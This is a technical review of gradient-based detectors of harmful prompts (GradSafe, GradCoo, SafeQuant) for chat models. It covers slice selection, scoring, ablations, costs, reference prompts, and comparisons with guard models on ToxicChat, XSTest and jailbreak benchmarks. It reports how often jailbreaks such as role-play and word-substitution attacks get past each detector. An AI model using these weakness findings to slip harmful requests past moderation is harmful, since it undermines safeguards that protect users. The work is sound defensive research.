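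At GradSafe's threshold of 1, the selected parameters comprise about 160,000 rows and 40,000 columns, or 8% of all slices, though Sheta and Masoudi describe them as a small set. If these slices are distributed evenly over the matrices, they cover roughly 15% of the parameters in the layers, or nearly a billion. Selection reduces the storage the detector needs, as Xie and colleagues point out, but the unsafe gradient reference still consists of at least 820 million numbers, compared with about 6.5 billion for the full gradient of the layers.

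Four prompts are also very few for choosing among 2.5 million slices, and many slices could pass by chance. In the rows discussed above, whose gradient is a common input multiplied by one number, only the sign differs between prompts. Such a row can have a gap above 1 only if the two unsafe prompts share one sign and the two safe prompts share the other. If coin flips decided the signs, this would happen in one row in eight (12.5%). The actual share of rows that pass is 11.78%. The close match is probably a coincidence, because real gradients mix many token positions and the cosines are rarely so extreme. Still, a large number of passing slices is not in itself evidence that a model stores its safety training in them.

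A simple control would be to swap the labels, treating the fake-news request and the cake recipe as the "unsafe" pair, and count the slices that pass the same procedure. If the count were again near 200,000, most of the original set would probably reflect accidental differences between the four texts. Xie and colleagues report counts only for the correct labels.

The detector can still work if some slices were selected by chance. On a new prompt, such a slice should be about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so these errors may largely cancel in an average over 200,000 slices, leaving the contribution of the slices that do respond to unsafe requests. This would explain how a crude selection from four prompts can work on thousands of others. It would also mean that a slice's selection is only weak evidence that the slice itself responds to unsafe requests.

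### What selection adds to detection

We cannot tell from the counts whether selection finds anything useful, so the detector's performance without selection is better evidence. Xie and colleagues tested this on ToxicChat with two versions of GradSafe. The averaging version scores a prompt by its mean cosine similarity over the selected slices. The classifier version feeds the cosine similarities into a logistic regression trained on ToxicChat's training half.

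To remove selection from the averaging version, they joined all the gradients into one long vector and computed a single cosine. Doing the same for the classifier would have given it only one input, and using all 2.5 million slices was not feasible, so they gave it one cosine for each named block of parameters, such as one layer's attention query matrix.

| Version | Gradients compared | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
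|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Selected slices | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| Averaging | Everything as one vector | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.678 | 0.631 |
| Classifier | Selected slices | 0.816 | 0.620 | 0.872 | 0.725 |
| Classifier | One cosine per block | 0.731 | 0.544 | 0.825 | 0.655 |

For the averaging version, the benefit of selection is almost entirely a reduction in false alarms. The selected slices produce about 80, compared with about 172 for the single vector. Both variants catch about two thirds of the 366 unsafe requests, 244 with selection and 248 without.

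The thresholds point to a possible reason. Xie and colleagues flagged prompts scoring above 0.25 when they used selected slices, but raised the threshold to 0.4 when they used the full gradient as a single vector, after looking at the distribution of scores. Safe prompts apparently score higher on the full gradient, perhaps because making "Sure" more likely requires some of the same parameter changes after any prompt. Selection would remove much of this shared part of the gradient, since it keeps only slices where the gradients of the safe reference prompts point away from those of the unsafe ones.

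Even so, much of the signal is present without selecting parameters. Using only two unsafe prompts and one cosine similarity, the single vector reaches an AUPRC of 0.633 on this test set, far above the 0.07 expected from guessing. This is practically equal to the 0.635 that Xie and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, a fine-tuned guard model.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right slices, because the comparison changes the weighting at the same time. In a single long vector, parts with large gradients dominate the cosine. Suppose a reference consists of two slices, (10, 0) and (1, 0), and a new prompt has (10, 0) and (−1, 0). The cosines for the two slices are 1 and −1, so their average is 0. Joined into one vector, the same numbers have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because the small slice contributes little. GradSafe weights every selected slice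 equally, and this alone might improve detection.

Two further tests would separate the effects. The first would average the cosines over all 2.5 million slices, weighting them equally but without selecting any. The second would average over 200,000 slices chosen at random. If either result came close to 0.755, the similarity gap would be contributing little. Xie and colleagues ran neither test, but in *SafeQuant*, Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier trained on randomly chosen gradient entries beat GradSafe's F1 on ToxicChat but fell well short of it on XSTest.

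The classifier results are harder to interpret. Selection raises the classifier's AUPRC by 0.085, compared with 0.122 for the averaging version. Xie and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller because training already acts as a kind of selection, in which the classifier can learn to give useless cosines little weight. That is plausible, but the two baselines also differ. Even without selection, the classifier had a separate cosine for each of a few hundred blocks, so large gradients in one block could not outweigh those in the others. That alone might explain the smaller gain. The classifier with selection also has about 200,000 inputs instead of a few hundred, which gives it more detail whether or not the slices are well chosen.

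The experiment covers one model, one test set and one run of each variant. Xie and colleagues report detection scores only for a gap threshold of 1, so it is unknown whether the 19,000 slices with gaps above 1.5 would do better than the 200,000 with gaps above 1, or whether the much larger set at 0.5 would do nearly as well. Testing the smallest set would be useful because storing about a tenth as many slices would make the reference much smaller.

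### Keeping every component

GradCoo is one detector that does not select parameters. Yang and colleagues divide the gradient by component, which is either an MLP or an attention head, one of the parallel units a layer uses to draw information from earlier positions in the text. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components, compared with GradSafe's 2.5 million slices. A head has about two million parameters and an MLP about 135 million, whereas a slice has at most 11,008.

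Yang and colleagues calculate a score for each component from its similarity to a safe and an unsafe reference, then average the scores over all components, so they need neither a similarity gap nor a threshold for selecting parameters. Components that don't distinguish safe from unsafe prompts stay in the average and dilute it. But using every component avoids the risk of selecting the wrong ones based on four reference prompts.

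GradCoo, which doesn't discard parameters, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest with the same model. A detector can therefore work well without selecting parameters. Selection may still help GradSafe, though, because GradCoo also uses a different similarity measure and adds a safe reference, and either change could explain its better result.

GradSafe's threshold of 1 would not work with GradCoo's measure. GradCoo takes the absolute value of every gradient entry, and two vectors without negative entries can't have a negative cosine. The gradient of a safe prompt could therefore never point against the unsafe reference, no slice could have a gap above 1, and GradSafe's rule would select nothing. GradCoo discards the opposing directions that GradSafe requires of a slice, yet it still separates safe from unsafe prompts on XSTest. Opposing directions may be useful to a detector that relies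 on plain cosine similarity, but they are not the only difference between the gradients of safe and unsafe prompts.

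## Screening a prompt: average score or trained classifier

Once GradSafe has its selected slices and their references, it can screen new prompts without further preparation. Xie and colleagues describe two versions. GradSafe-Zero averages the slices' cosine similarities, and GradSafe-Adapt feeds them into a trained classifier.

### From template to verdict

GradSafe-Zero takes five steps for each incoming prompt:

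1. Put the prompt into the template "You are a helpful assistant. Help me with the following query:" and add "Sure" as the reply.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss on "Sure", then backward to get the gradient.
3. On each of the roughly 200,000 selected slices, compute the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the stored unsafe gradient reference.
4. Average these similarities, with the same weight for every slice.
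5. Flag the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

In symbols, with S for the set of selected slices, g_s(p) for the prompt's gradient on slice s and r_s for the reference,

score(p) = (1/|S|) Σ cos(g_s(p), r_s)

GradSafe screens a prompt without having the model generate any text. Suppose there were only four slices, with similarities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. The score would be their average, 0.30, so GradSafe would flag the prompt even though its gradient points away from the reference on one slice. If the first similarity were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the score would be 0.20 and the prompt would pass.

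On ToxicChat, GradSafe-Zero caught about 244 of the 366 unsafe requests and wrongly flagged about 80 of the 4,717 safe ones, or 1.7%. A service that received a million requests a day with the same mix would turn away roughly 16,000 safe ones and pass 24,000 unsafe ones to the model, which might still refuse them. On XSTest, with the same threshold, the detector caught 190 of the 200 unsafe questions and wrongly flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, or 13%. Those safe questions were written to look unsafe.

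Xie and colleagues don't explain how they chose the threshold of 0.25, and it doesn't carry over to other models. Sheta and Masoudi tuned a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic harmless conversations and got about 0.02. A tuned threshold may not carry over to other users of the same model either. When they scored three user messages at a time, their tuned threshold flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of 2,000 real ones. GradSafe-Zero needs no training, but an operator still needs a sample of ordinary traffic to set the threshold.

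### Comparisons with guard models

In 2024, GradSafe-Zero had a higher AUPRC than Llama Guard on both test sets, ToxicChat (0.755 against 0.635) and XSTest (0.936 against 0.889). Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to GradSafe-Zero.

On undisguised requests, the two approaches perform similarly. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. GradSafe had an F1 of 0.93 and Llama Guard 0.95. Both caught nearly all the harmful requests, but GradSafe flagged 12% of the harmless ones and Llama Guard 6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, also tested as a filter, had the same F1 as GradSafe and flagged 14% of the harmless requests.

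The detectors differ more clearly on jailbreaks. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with various detectors and averaged the results over six kinds of jailbreak. In the table, "passed" is the share of jailbreaks that the detector let through, and "succeeded" is the share that also drew a harmful answer from the model.

| Detector | Passed | Succeeded | Time per prompt | Extra GPU memory |
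|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.98% | – | – |
| GradSafe | 62.85% | 9.80% | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB |
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 9.20% | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
| WildGuard | 39.02% | 6.25% | 4.77 s | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 24.13% | 4.48% | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 0.11% | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB |

WildGuard is a guard model from 2024, and GuardReasoner, from 2025, reasons step by step before it gives a verdict. SelfGrader is Zhang and colleagues' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It has the chat model grade a prompt from 0 to 100 and reads the probability of each number. Like GradSafe, it uses an existing chat model, but it needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

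*SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, reports similar pass rates over nine kinds of attack: 64.0% for GradSafe, 70.4% for the original Llama Guard, 35.2% for WildGuard and 28.0% for GuardReasoner. Newer versions of Llama Guard do better. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which runs detectors on encrypted prompts, 38.7% of jailbreaks got past Llama Guard 3 and 62.3% got past GradSafe. The encryption changed only 0.3% of the verdicts. These studies used the same model and largely the same attacks, so their agreement confirms the measurements but is weak evidence about other models or attacks.

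The comparison in *HE-Guardrail* also depends on each detector's threshold. GradSafe flagged only 3 of 1,805 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 33. *HE-Guardrail* kept GradSafe's threshold of 0.25, which is evidently strict for Llama 3. A lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks but also flagged more harmless prompts. It is therefore unclear which detector would perform better at the same false positive rate.

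A more serious weakness is that GradSafe missed almost all the jailbreaks that worked, and a different threshold might not fix this. According to the rates in *HE-Guardrail*, GradSafe flagged about 607 of the 2,215 jailbreaks. Without any detector, about 297 drew a harmful answer, and GradSafe stopped only three of those, while Llama Guard 3 stopped about 70. The mix of attacks doesn't explain this, because the same pattern appears within the largest set, 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. GradSafe flagged 401 of them, but only one of the 143 that worked.

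GradSafe thus mostly flagged prompts that Llama 3 would have refused anyway. This would be expected if the gradient reflects the model's tendency to refuse, since a jailbreak that removes the tendency would also remove the signal. When the same model both screens and answers prompts, the detector may add little protection. It could be more useful for screening prompts to a model with weaker refusal training, or for finding users who repeatedly try to obtain harmful answers.

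GradSafe does have the advantage over Llama Guard 3 in conversations where the detector sees only the user's messages. Sheta and Masoudi gave both detectors three messages at a time. GradSafe's AUROC was 0.76 with Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. They attribute the low score to the test's omission of the model's replies, which Meta designed Llama Guard 3 to read as well.

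### Learning a weight for each slice

The average in GradSafe-Zero treats every slice as equally informative, although some slices probably passed the selection by chance. GradSafe-Adapt uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each slice from labelled prompts:

t = b + Σ w_s cos(g_s(p), r_s)

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

GradSafe-Zero's rule is the special case in which every weight w_s is 1/|S| and b is −0.25, because t is then positive exactly when the average similarity is above 0.25. Training gives more weight to slices that separate the labelled prompts well. A slice that responds to requests for stories, for example, can end up with a weight near or below zero.

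Training on one half of ToxicChat raised AUPRC on the other half by 0.06 but F1 by only 0.02. GradSafe-Adapt caught about 319 of the 366 unsafe requests, up from 244 without training, but false alarms rose from 80 to about 196. The higher AUPRC means the trained classifier ranks prompts more accurately, so a stricter threshold might improve F1 further.

Training the classifier takes less data and computation than fine-tuning a guard model. With a fifth of the training half, or about 1,000 prompts, GradSafe-Adapt performed about as well as a Llama Guard that Meta had fine-tuned on the whole half. The logistic regression adjusts one weight per slice and leaves the language model unchanged, but each training prompt first needs its own backward pass.

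These results come from a favourable test, because ToxicChat's two halves are random samples of the same traffic and weights that suit one half should suit the other. With about 200,000 weights and only 5,083 training prompts, the classifier can also easily learn accidental features of the data. XSTest has no training set, and Xie and colleagues report no results for GradSafe-Adapt on it, so there is no evidence that weights learned on ToxicChat work on other datasets.

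### SafeQuant: classifying the pattern of large gradients

SafeQuant, a detector by Padakandla and colleagues, relies more heavily on training. It records where a prompt's gradients are large, and a classifier learns which patterns indicate harm. It uses no reference prompts and does not compare the gradients with an unsafe reference.

SafeQuant also pairs the prompt with "Sure", but it uses gradients only from the last five transformer layers, on the grounds that later layers hold more of a text's meaning. It stacks their weight gradients into one table, transposing some matrices so that every row has 4,096 entries. For Llama-2 7B, this gives 247,040 rows and about a billion entries. For each neuron, SafeQuant sets the 200 entries with the largest absolute values to 1 and all others to 0, which discards every entry's sign and exact size. If each neuron corresponds to a row, this leaves about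 49 million ones. That reading fits Padakandla and colleagues' remark that the 200 entries are roughly the top 5%, but their complexity analysis describes taking the top 200 in each column.

A billion zeros and ones are still too many for an ordinary classifier, so SafeQuant compresses the table. It cuts the columns into 16 blocks of 256 and uses K-means clustering to sort each block's rows into 20 groups with similar patterns. It keeps only each group's average, called a centroid. If a third of the rows in a group have a 1 in some position, the centroid has 0.33 there. The 16 blocks together yield 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, about 12,000 times fewer than in the original table.

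A support vector machine then classifies this list. It places the boundary between safe and harmful training prompts as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. SafeQuant uses a radial basis function kernel, which compares a new prompt with stored training prompts by distance. This allows a curved boundary, whereas logistic regression can only produce a flat one.

Because of the compression, SafeQuant doesn't identify a fixed set of safety-critical parameters, even in the discriminative sense. The large entries differ from prompt to prompt, and the centroids don't show which rows they came from. The compression could also cause errors. K-means produces its groups in no natural order, but the classifier compares the lists entry by entry, so two similar prompts could look different merely because their centroids are in a different order. Padakandla and colleagues describe no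 step that aligns the centroids, although starting every clustering from the same point might help.

The SafeQuant paper tests its method on four sets of prompts. WildJailbreak contains elaborate persuasion and role-play. WordGame, created for the paper and based on an earlier attack, replaces key words in a request with innocent ones and supplies a list for translating them back. The random variant of SafeQuant chooses gradient entries at random instead of taking the largest. All figures are F1 scores.

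| Test set | Model | GradSafe-Zero | SafeQuant, random entries | SafeQuant, largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-2 7B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Llama-2 7B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | Llama-3 8B | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| WordGame | Llama-3 8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

SafeQuant also beat Gradient Cuff, a detector based on the size of a gradient, which scored 0.73 on WildJailbreak and 0.59 on WordGame. Padakandla and colleagues also combined both sets with three automated methods for producing jailbreaks. At most 5.9% of the attacks succeeded against SafeQuant in any combination, compared with between 5.3% and 83.4% against GradSafe.

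### How fair the comparison is

The largest gaps are on WildJailbreak and WordGame, where SafeQuant had far more examples to learn from than GradSafe. Padakandla and colleagues trained SafeQuant on 80% of each set (800 of the 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 960 of the 1,200 WordGame prompts). GradSafe had only its four reference prompts, none of which uses word substitution. A classifier trained on hundreds of examples of a disguise should recognise it more often than a detector given no examples of it.

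GradSafe may also have had an unsuitable threshold. On WordGame its precision was 0.64 but its recall was only 0.14, as one would expect if the threshold was too high for Llama 3. However, its false alarms on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, suggest a threshold that was too low. Padakandla and colleagues found that Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.1% to 42.6% when GradSafe screened the questions, so GradSafe must have blocked about a fifth of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. In *HE-Guardrail*, it flagged only 0.17% of harmless prompts with a model of the same family. Padakandla and colleagues don't give their threshold. They also don't report AUPRC, which would have measured how well GradSafe ranks these prompts regardless of threshold.

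ToxicChat allows a fairer comparison because SafeQuant and GradSafe-Adapt can both learn from its training half. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that SafeQuant was tested on the same 5,083 requests.

| Detector | Unsafe requests caught, of 366 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 244 | 80 | 0.71 |
| GradSafe-Adapt | 319 | 196 | 0.73 |
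| SafeQuant, random entries | about 275 | about 77 | 0.76 |
| SafeQuant, largest entries | about 315 | about 56 | 0.85 |

SafeQuant caught nearly as many unsafe requests as GradSafe-Adapt with less than a third as many false alarms, so training data doesn't explain all of its advantage. The rest could come from its more flexible classifier or from its record of where the gradients are large, but no experiment separates these two effects.

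The random variant selects gradient entries without regard to their importance, yet it beat both versions of GradSafe on ToxicChat and came within 0.01 of the full SafeQuant on WildJailbreak. Information that separates safe from unsafe prompts seems to be spread widely through the gradient, and a classifier with enough examples can extract it from a random sample of entries. The full SafeQuant, which selects the largest entries, scored 0.09 higher than the random variant on ToxicChat and 0.15 higher on WordGame. But it also replaces the gradient values with ones, while the random variant keeps them, so part of the improvement may come from discarding the values.

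GradSafe beat SafeQuant only on XSTest, and that comparison may also be uneven. Padakandla and colleagues describe XSTest as having about 300 prompts, although the full set has 450, and they don't say how they trained SafeQuant for it. Their figures for GradSafe match those that Xie and colleagues published for the full set, so the two detectors may have been tested on different prompts.

To see whether SafeQuant works on new kinds of harm, Padakandla and colleagues left out one WordGame category at a time, trained on the other five and tested on the missing one.

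| Category left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 92% |
| Hate and violence | 91% |
| Malware | 90% |
| Child abuse | 89% |
| Economic harm | 86% |

A similar test on persuasion prompts from a different collection gave 95% to 98%. SafeQuant can evidently classify prompts on a new topic, but both tests used a kind of disguise it had already been trained on. The WordGame accuracies are surprisingly high. In the main experiment, where SafeQuant was trained on every category, its precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.78 correspond to an accuracy of only about 80% on a balanced set. The left-out categories should have been harder, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

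SafeQuant's settings are another reason for caution. Padakandla and colleagues chose them on WordGame, where accuracy was 67% with 10 centroids per block, 87% with 20 and 73% with 40. These jumps suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings, which may need retuning for other data. The researchers don't mention a separate set of prompts for tuning. If they tuned on the test prompts, the WordGame score overstates the method's accuracy.

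### What a backward pass costs

All these detectors must run a backward pass for every prompt, which ordinary use of a chat model doesn't require. *Grad Detect* (2026), which uses a similar technique to detect false answers, provides the clearest measurement of the added time. With Qwen2.5-3B on an A100 graphics card, the forward pass took 45 milliseconds. The backward pass added 38, comparing gradients 3, and the final classifier 6, for a total of 92.

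Selecting slices saves little time. Xie and colleagues point out that fewer slices mean fewer comparisons, but comparisons take up only a small part of the total time. If any selected slice lies in an early layer, the backward pass still has to reach it. Using only late layers saves more because the backward pass can stop sooner. With the last five layers, the total time in *Grad Detect* fell to 68 milliseconds. SafeQuant could benefit in the same way, but it also has to cluster hundreds of thousands of rows for each prompt. Padakandla and colleagues acknowledge that it may be slower than GradSafe.

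Measured times for GradSafe itself are much longer. Zhang and colleagues recorded 3.23 seconds per prompt. Xin and colleagues recorded 40.67 seconds, against 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard. Their text gives these times in milliseconds and their table in seconds, but seconds must be right, because otherwise o3's reply time in the same list would be 7 milliseconds. A backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, so it can't explain a more than thousandfold difference. Inefficient software is a likelier cause, for instance if it compares the slices one by one. Xin and colleagues also timed the detectors on attacks that unfold over long conversations, which may have added to the time.

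Even a well-written gradient detector would be slower than a small classifier. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a detector based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, took 0.012 seconds per prompt and 0.4 GB of memory, while Llama Guard 2 took 0.14 seconds and 16 GB. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for prompts with images that takes 0.058 seconds, and lists GradSafe among the heavier alternatives. Some gradient detectors also have to compute several gradients. Sheta and Masoudi's method needs one backward pass for every user message in a conversation, and a detector with two fixed replies, such as that of Chiniya and colleagues, needs a gradient for each reply.

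Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. At two bytes per number, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB and its full gradient another 16 GB. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues measured 50.6 GB for GradSafe, more than one of their 48 GB graphics cards can hold. The stored reference adds only about 1.6 GB, for 820 million numbers. SafeQuant instead stores 81,920 numbers for each training prompt, or at most 416 million after training on ToxicChat.

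*HE-Guardrail* contains two ideas that would also save memory and time when screening unencrypted prompts. It compares each gradient slice with its reference as soon as the backward pass produces it, adds the result to a running total and discards the slice, so memory never has to hold the full gradient. It also reuses the forward pass that the model runs to answer the prompt, and does the check on a second graphics card while the model writes its reply. In its tests, the verdict was always ready before the reply was finished, so the check added no delay for users. The operator still has to pay for the second card, and the detector has to use the same template as the live conversation.

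Screening requires access to the weights of the model that computes the gradients, but a different model can answer the prompt. Xie and colleagues couldn't run GradSafe on GPT-4's gradients, but Xin and colleagues used GradSafe to screen attacks aimed at GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A company that does this has to run an open-weight model alongside its main one, as it would with a guard model. The verdicts depend on what the open-weight model has learned to refuse.

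## Choosing the reference prompts

GradSafe's verdicts also depend on its four reference prompts. To see how much, Xie and colleagues put together a pool of ten unsafe and ten safe prompts with ChatGPT's help, including the original four, and drew different reference sets from it. The unsafe half of the pool is lopsided:

| Kind of request | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims | 7 | China (twice), global warming, an alien invasion, smoking, an iPhone recall, a bank's collapse |
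| Drugs | 1 | An advertisement for the dark web |
| Weapons | 1 | Instructions for a bomb |
| Pornography | 1 | A story, requested through a role-play jailbreak |

The safe prompts ask for recipes, household and hobby instructions, and stories about pets, holidays and personal challenges. None touches on a sensitive subject.

Some of the unsafe prompts closely match safe ones in wording. The bomb and cake requests differ in one word, and one prompt on each side opens with the same long description of a storyteller. Such pairs help cancel out the effect of wording. The standard four prompts include no such pair, and the only role-play among them is unsafe, so the unsafe gradient reference may partly reflect the role-play format.

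### What the safe and unsafe prompts do

GradSafe uses both safe and unsafe prompts to select slices, but it stores only the average gradient of the unsafe prompts as the reference. Replacing a safe prompt, such as the cake recipe, can therefore change which slices are selected but not the reference on a slice that stays selected, while replacing an unsafe prompt, such as the fake-news request, can change both.

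The safe prompts are still necessary because the average of one group shows where that group lies, but not which direction leads away from the other group. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) illustrates this with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Kadadekar first scored chatbot responses by their cosine similarity to the average safe response. On two datasets with human labels, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.55, close to chance. Unsafe responses can even be more similar to the safe average than safe responses are. Scoring along the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.74.

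GradSafe could have the same problem in reverse, since it scores prompts only against the average unsafe gradient. Selecting slices offers some protection, because it keeps only those where the gradients of the safe reference prompts point, on average, away from that unsafe average. But the safe reference prompts are a cake recipe and a pet story, and a harmless question about contraception may have quite a different gradient.

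Safe prompts affect the scores more directly in GradCoo. Yang and colleagues also store a safe reference, so changing a safe prompt can change every score.

Chiniya and colleagues use essentially the whole pool, ten prompts of each kind, in their dual-reply detector. According to their description of the method, these 20 prompts also set the detection thresholds. That would be risky, because the unsafe prompts score artificially high when compared with their own average. According to their results section, however, the thresholds come from precision-recall curves for ToxicChat and XSTest. In that case, the thresholds are set on the test data, which makes the results look better than they should.

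### Tests of number and choice

Xie and colleagues drew 2, 5 or 10 unsafe prompts from the pool while keeping the two standard safe prompts, then did the reverse. They repeated each draw ten times and measured AUPRC on XSTest. The table gives means and standard deviations. The last column has no standard deviation because a draw of ten always uses the same prompts.

| Side varied | 2 prompts | 5 prompts | 10 prompts |
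|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.911 ± 0.042 | 0.928 ± 0.022 | 0.932 |
| Safe | 0.934 ± 0.002 | 0.935 ± 0.001 | 0.934 |

The choice of unsafe prompts matters most when there are only two. The published pair scores 0.936, better than the average random pair and slightly better than all ten prompts together. A pair one standard deviation below the mean would score 0.869, below Llama Guard's 0.889. GradSafe's lead over Llama Guard on XSTest therefore holds for the published pair and the average pair, but probably not for every pair in the pool. Xie and colleagues took the published pair from earlier work on jailbreaks, and they don't say whether they tried others first.

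They conclude that more unsafe prompts improve performance and make it more stable. The evidence for improved performance is weak. With ten draws, the standard error of the mean for pairs is about 0.013, so chance could easily explain the rise from 0.911 to 0.928.

The small pool partly explains the greater stability. Two random sets of five from a pool of ten share half their prompts on average, so they tend to give similar results. If each prompt contributed separately to the score, this overlap and ordinary averaging would together reduce the standard deviation from 0.042 to 0.021, almost exactly as observed. With fresh prompts for every draw, averaging alone would reduce it only to about 0.027.

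The choice of safe prompts hardly affects the result. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the safe prompts' smaller influence on the unsafe gradient reference, but in the standard procedure they have no influence on it. Either different safe prompts select much the same slices, or different slices work equally well. Counting the slices that two selections share would show which explanation is right. The test is also limited because the safe prompts in the pool are very similar, differing mainly in the hobby they mention.

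GradCoo is less sensitive to the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues tried one to six pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe prompt, and drew five sets of each size from the same pool. Performance on XSTest rose slightly with more pairs, and the standard deviation stayed below 1%. GradCoo may be stable because it rescales the gradients, or because it doesn't select slices, so a poor choice of prompts can't make it select the wrong ones.

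Chiniya and colleagues also discuss sensitivity to the reference prompts, but their evidence is a table reprinted, with credit, from GradSafe. The table covers a detector that uses only "Sure" and one reference. Nobody has published such a test for the dual-reply detector, so the three papers contain two experiments on this point, both on XSTest with prompts from the same pool.

### Why stability on XSTest doesn't show coverage

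A reference set has good coverage if it lets the detector recognise the full range of harmful requests. GradSafe's pool covers little compared with recent test sets. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which compares safeguards, uses 330 plainly harmful prompts, 30 for each harm category. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) builds separate datasets for 12 categories to look for safety-related neurons. These categories include privacy violations, discrimination, cybercrime and human trafficking, none of which appears in GradSafe's pool.

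Narrow reference prompts would not matter if all harmful requests produced similar gradients, and results on XSTest partly support this. The standard pair of reference prompts concerns fake news and pornography, yet GradSafe caught 190 of the 200 unsafe questions, many of them about violence. The gradient signal evidently transfers between kinds of harm, at least for short, blunt questions.

The gradient pattern from the reference prompts doesn't always carry over to other harmful requests. Chiniya and colleagues list requests that GradSafe missed on ToxicChat, including three about ways to kill someone, overloading an electrical system to create a hazard, and hiding a camera in a sister's room. Their detector caught all three. We can't attribute this to reference prompts that cover more kinds of harm, because theirs include a bomb request but nothing about privacy, and the detector also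 uses a second reply. They chose these examples to show their method's strengths, and neither they nor Xie and colleagues report recall by kind of harm.

XSTest is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of better coverage, because GradSafe misses only ten of its unsafe questions. On ToxicChat it misses about 122 of 366, which leaves far more room for improvement. It would be more informative to repeat the test of the number and choice of reference prompts on ToxicChat, or to leave one kind of harm out of the references and measure recall on that kind.

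Some of the labels are debatable too. A developer might well allow an article arguing against global warming, or a story about an alien invasion. Another prompt asks for an article "acknowledging the fictional health benefits" of smoking, which could mean explaining that the benefits are fictional. If the refusal-conflict hypothesis is right, the method depends on whether the model would refuse each prompt. Generating one reply per prompt would check this, but neither Xie and colleagues nor Chiniya and colleagues report doing so.

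The best choice of prompts could differ between models. Sheta and colleagues used the same unsafe prompts to build references for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the detector worked far better with Llama. They didn't try other prompts for Qwen. The prompts can't be useless for Qwen models, however, because GradCoo takes its references from the same pool and performed well on XSTest with a Qwen-2.5 model of the same size. GradCoo may have done better because it compares gradients differently or because the test set was easier.

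### Borderline safe prompts

Chiniya and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by adding harmless prompts on personal relationships, health and law to the safe references. Their detector and GradSafe both flagged a question about how to kindly ask a roommate to move out, one about how to have sex without getting pregnant, and the question about tax evasion and fraud. They say the added prompts would move the boundary without retraining the model, but they report no test of this, and neither do Xie and colleagues or Yang and colleagues.

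The proposal is in tension with the table that Chiniya and colleagues reprint, in which changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. Both can be right only if borderline prompts have a much stronger effect than prompts about pasta recipes and knitting tutorials. This is possible, because a borderline prompt's gradient may point towards the unsafe reference on many slices, and each such prompt lowers the similarity gap on those slices.

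The size of the effect depends on how many prompts the safe set already has. Suppose that on some slice the unsafe prompts have a mean cosine of 0.9 with the reference and the safe prompts a mean of −0.4, for a gap of 1.3. The table shows how the gap changes when borderline prompts with a cosine of 0.9 join the safe set.

| Safe prompts at the start | Borderline prompts added | New safe mean | New gap | Above 1? |
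|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.87 | No |
| 10 | 1 | −0.28 | 1.18 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | −0.10 | 1.00 | No |

One borderline prompt is enough to remove the slice from GradSafe's selection, but three are needed with the ten safe prompts that Chiniya and colleagues use. Removing such slices should reduce false alarms on similar questions. It could also reduce recall, because harmful requests on the same subjects may score highly on the same slices. In GradCoo, a borderline prompt would go directly into the stored safe reference, which could also reduce recall.

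In a small trial on conversations, Sheta and colleagues estimated which gradient directions harmless conversations share and removed those directions before scoring. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70, and they conclude that the harmless directions overlap with the signal from attacks. This is the closest measurement to the proposal to add a few safe prompts to the selection step, but their method is much blunter, so the result is more a warning than a test of the proposal.

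Studies of other detectors suggest that borderline examples need to be varied. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe flagged harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks when its threshold was set using only harmless prompts with alarming wording, but not when the threshold was based on a broader mix. *NeuroArmor* (2026) uses safe versions of prompts as references in a jailbreak defence that also relies on internal representations. Its remaining false alarms are concentrated on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult borderline prompts.

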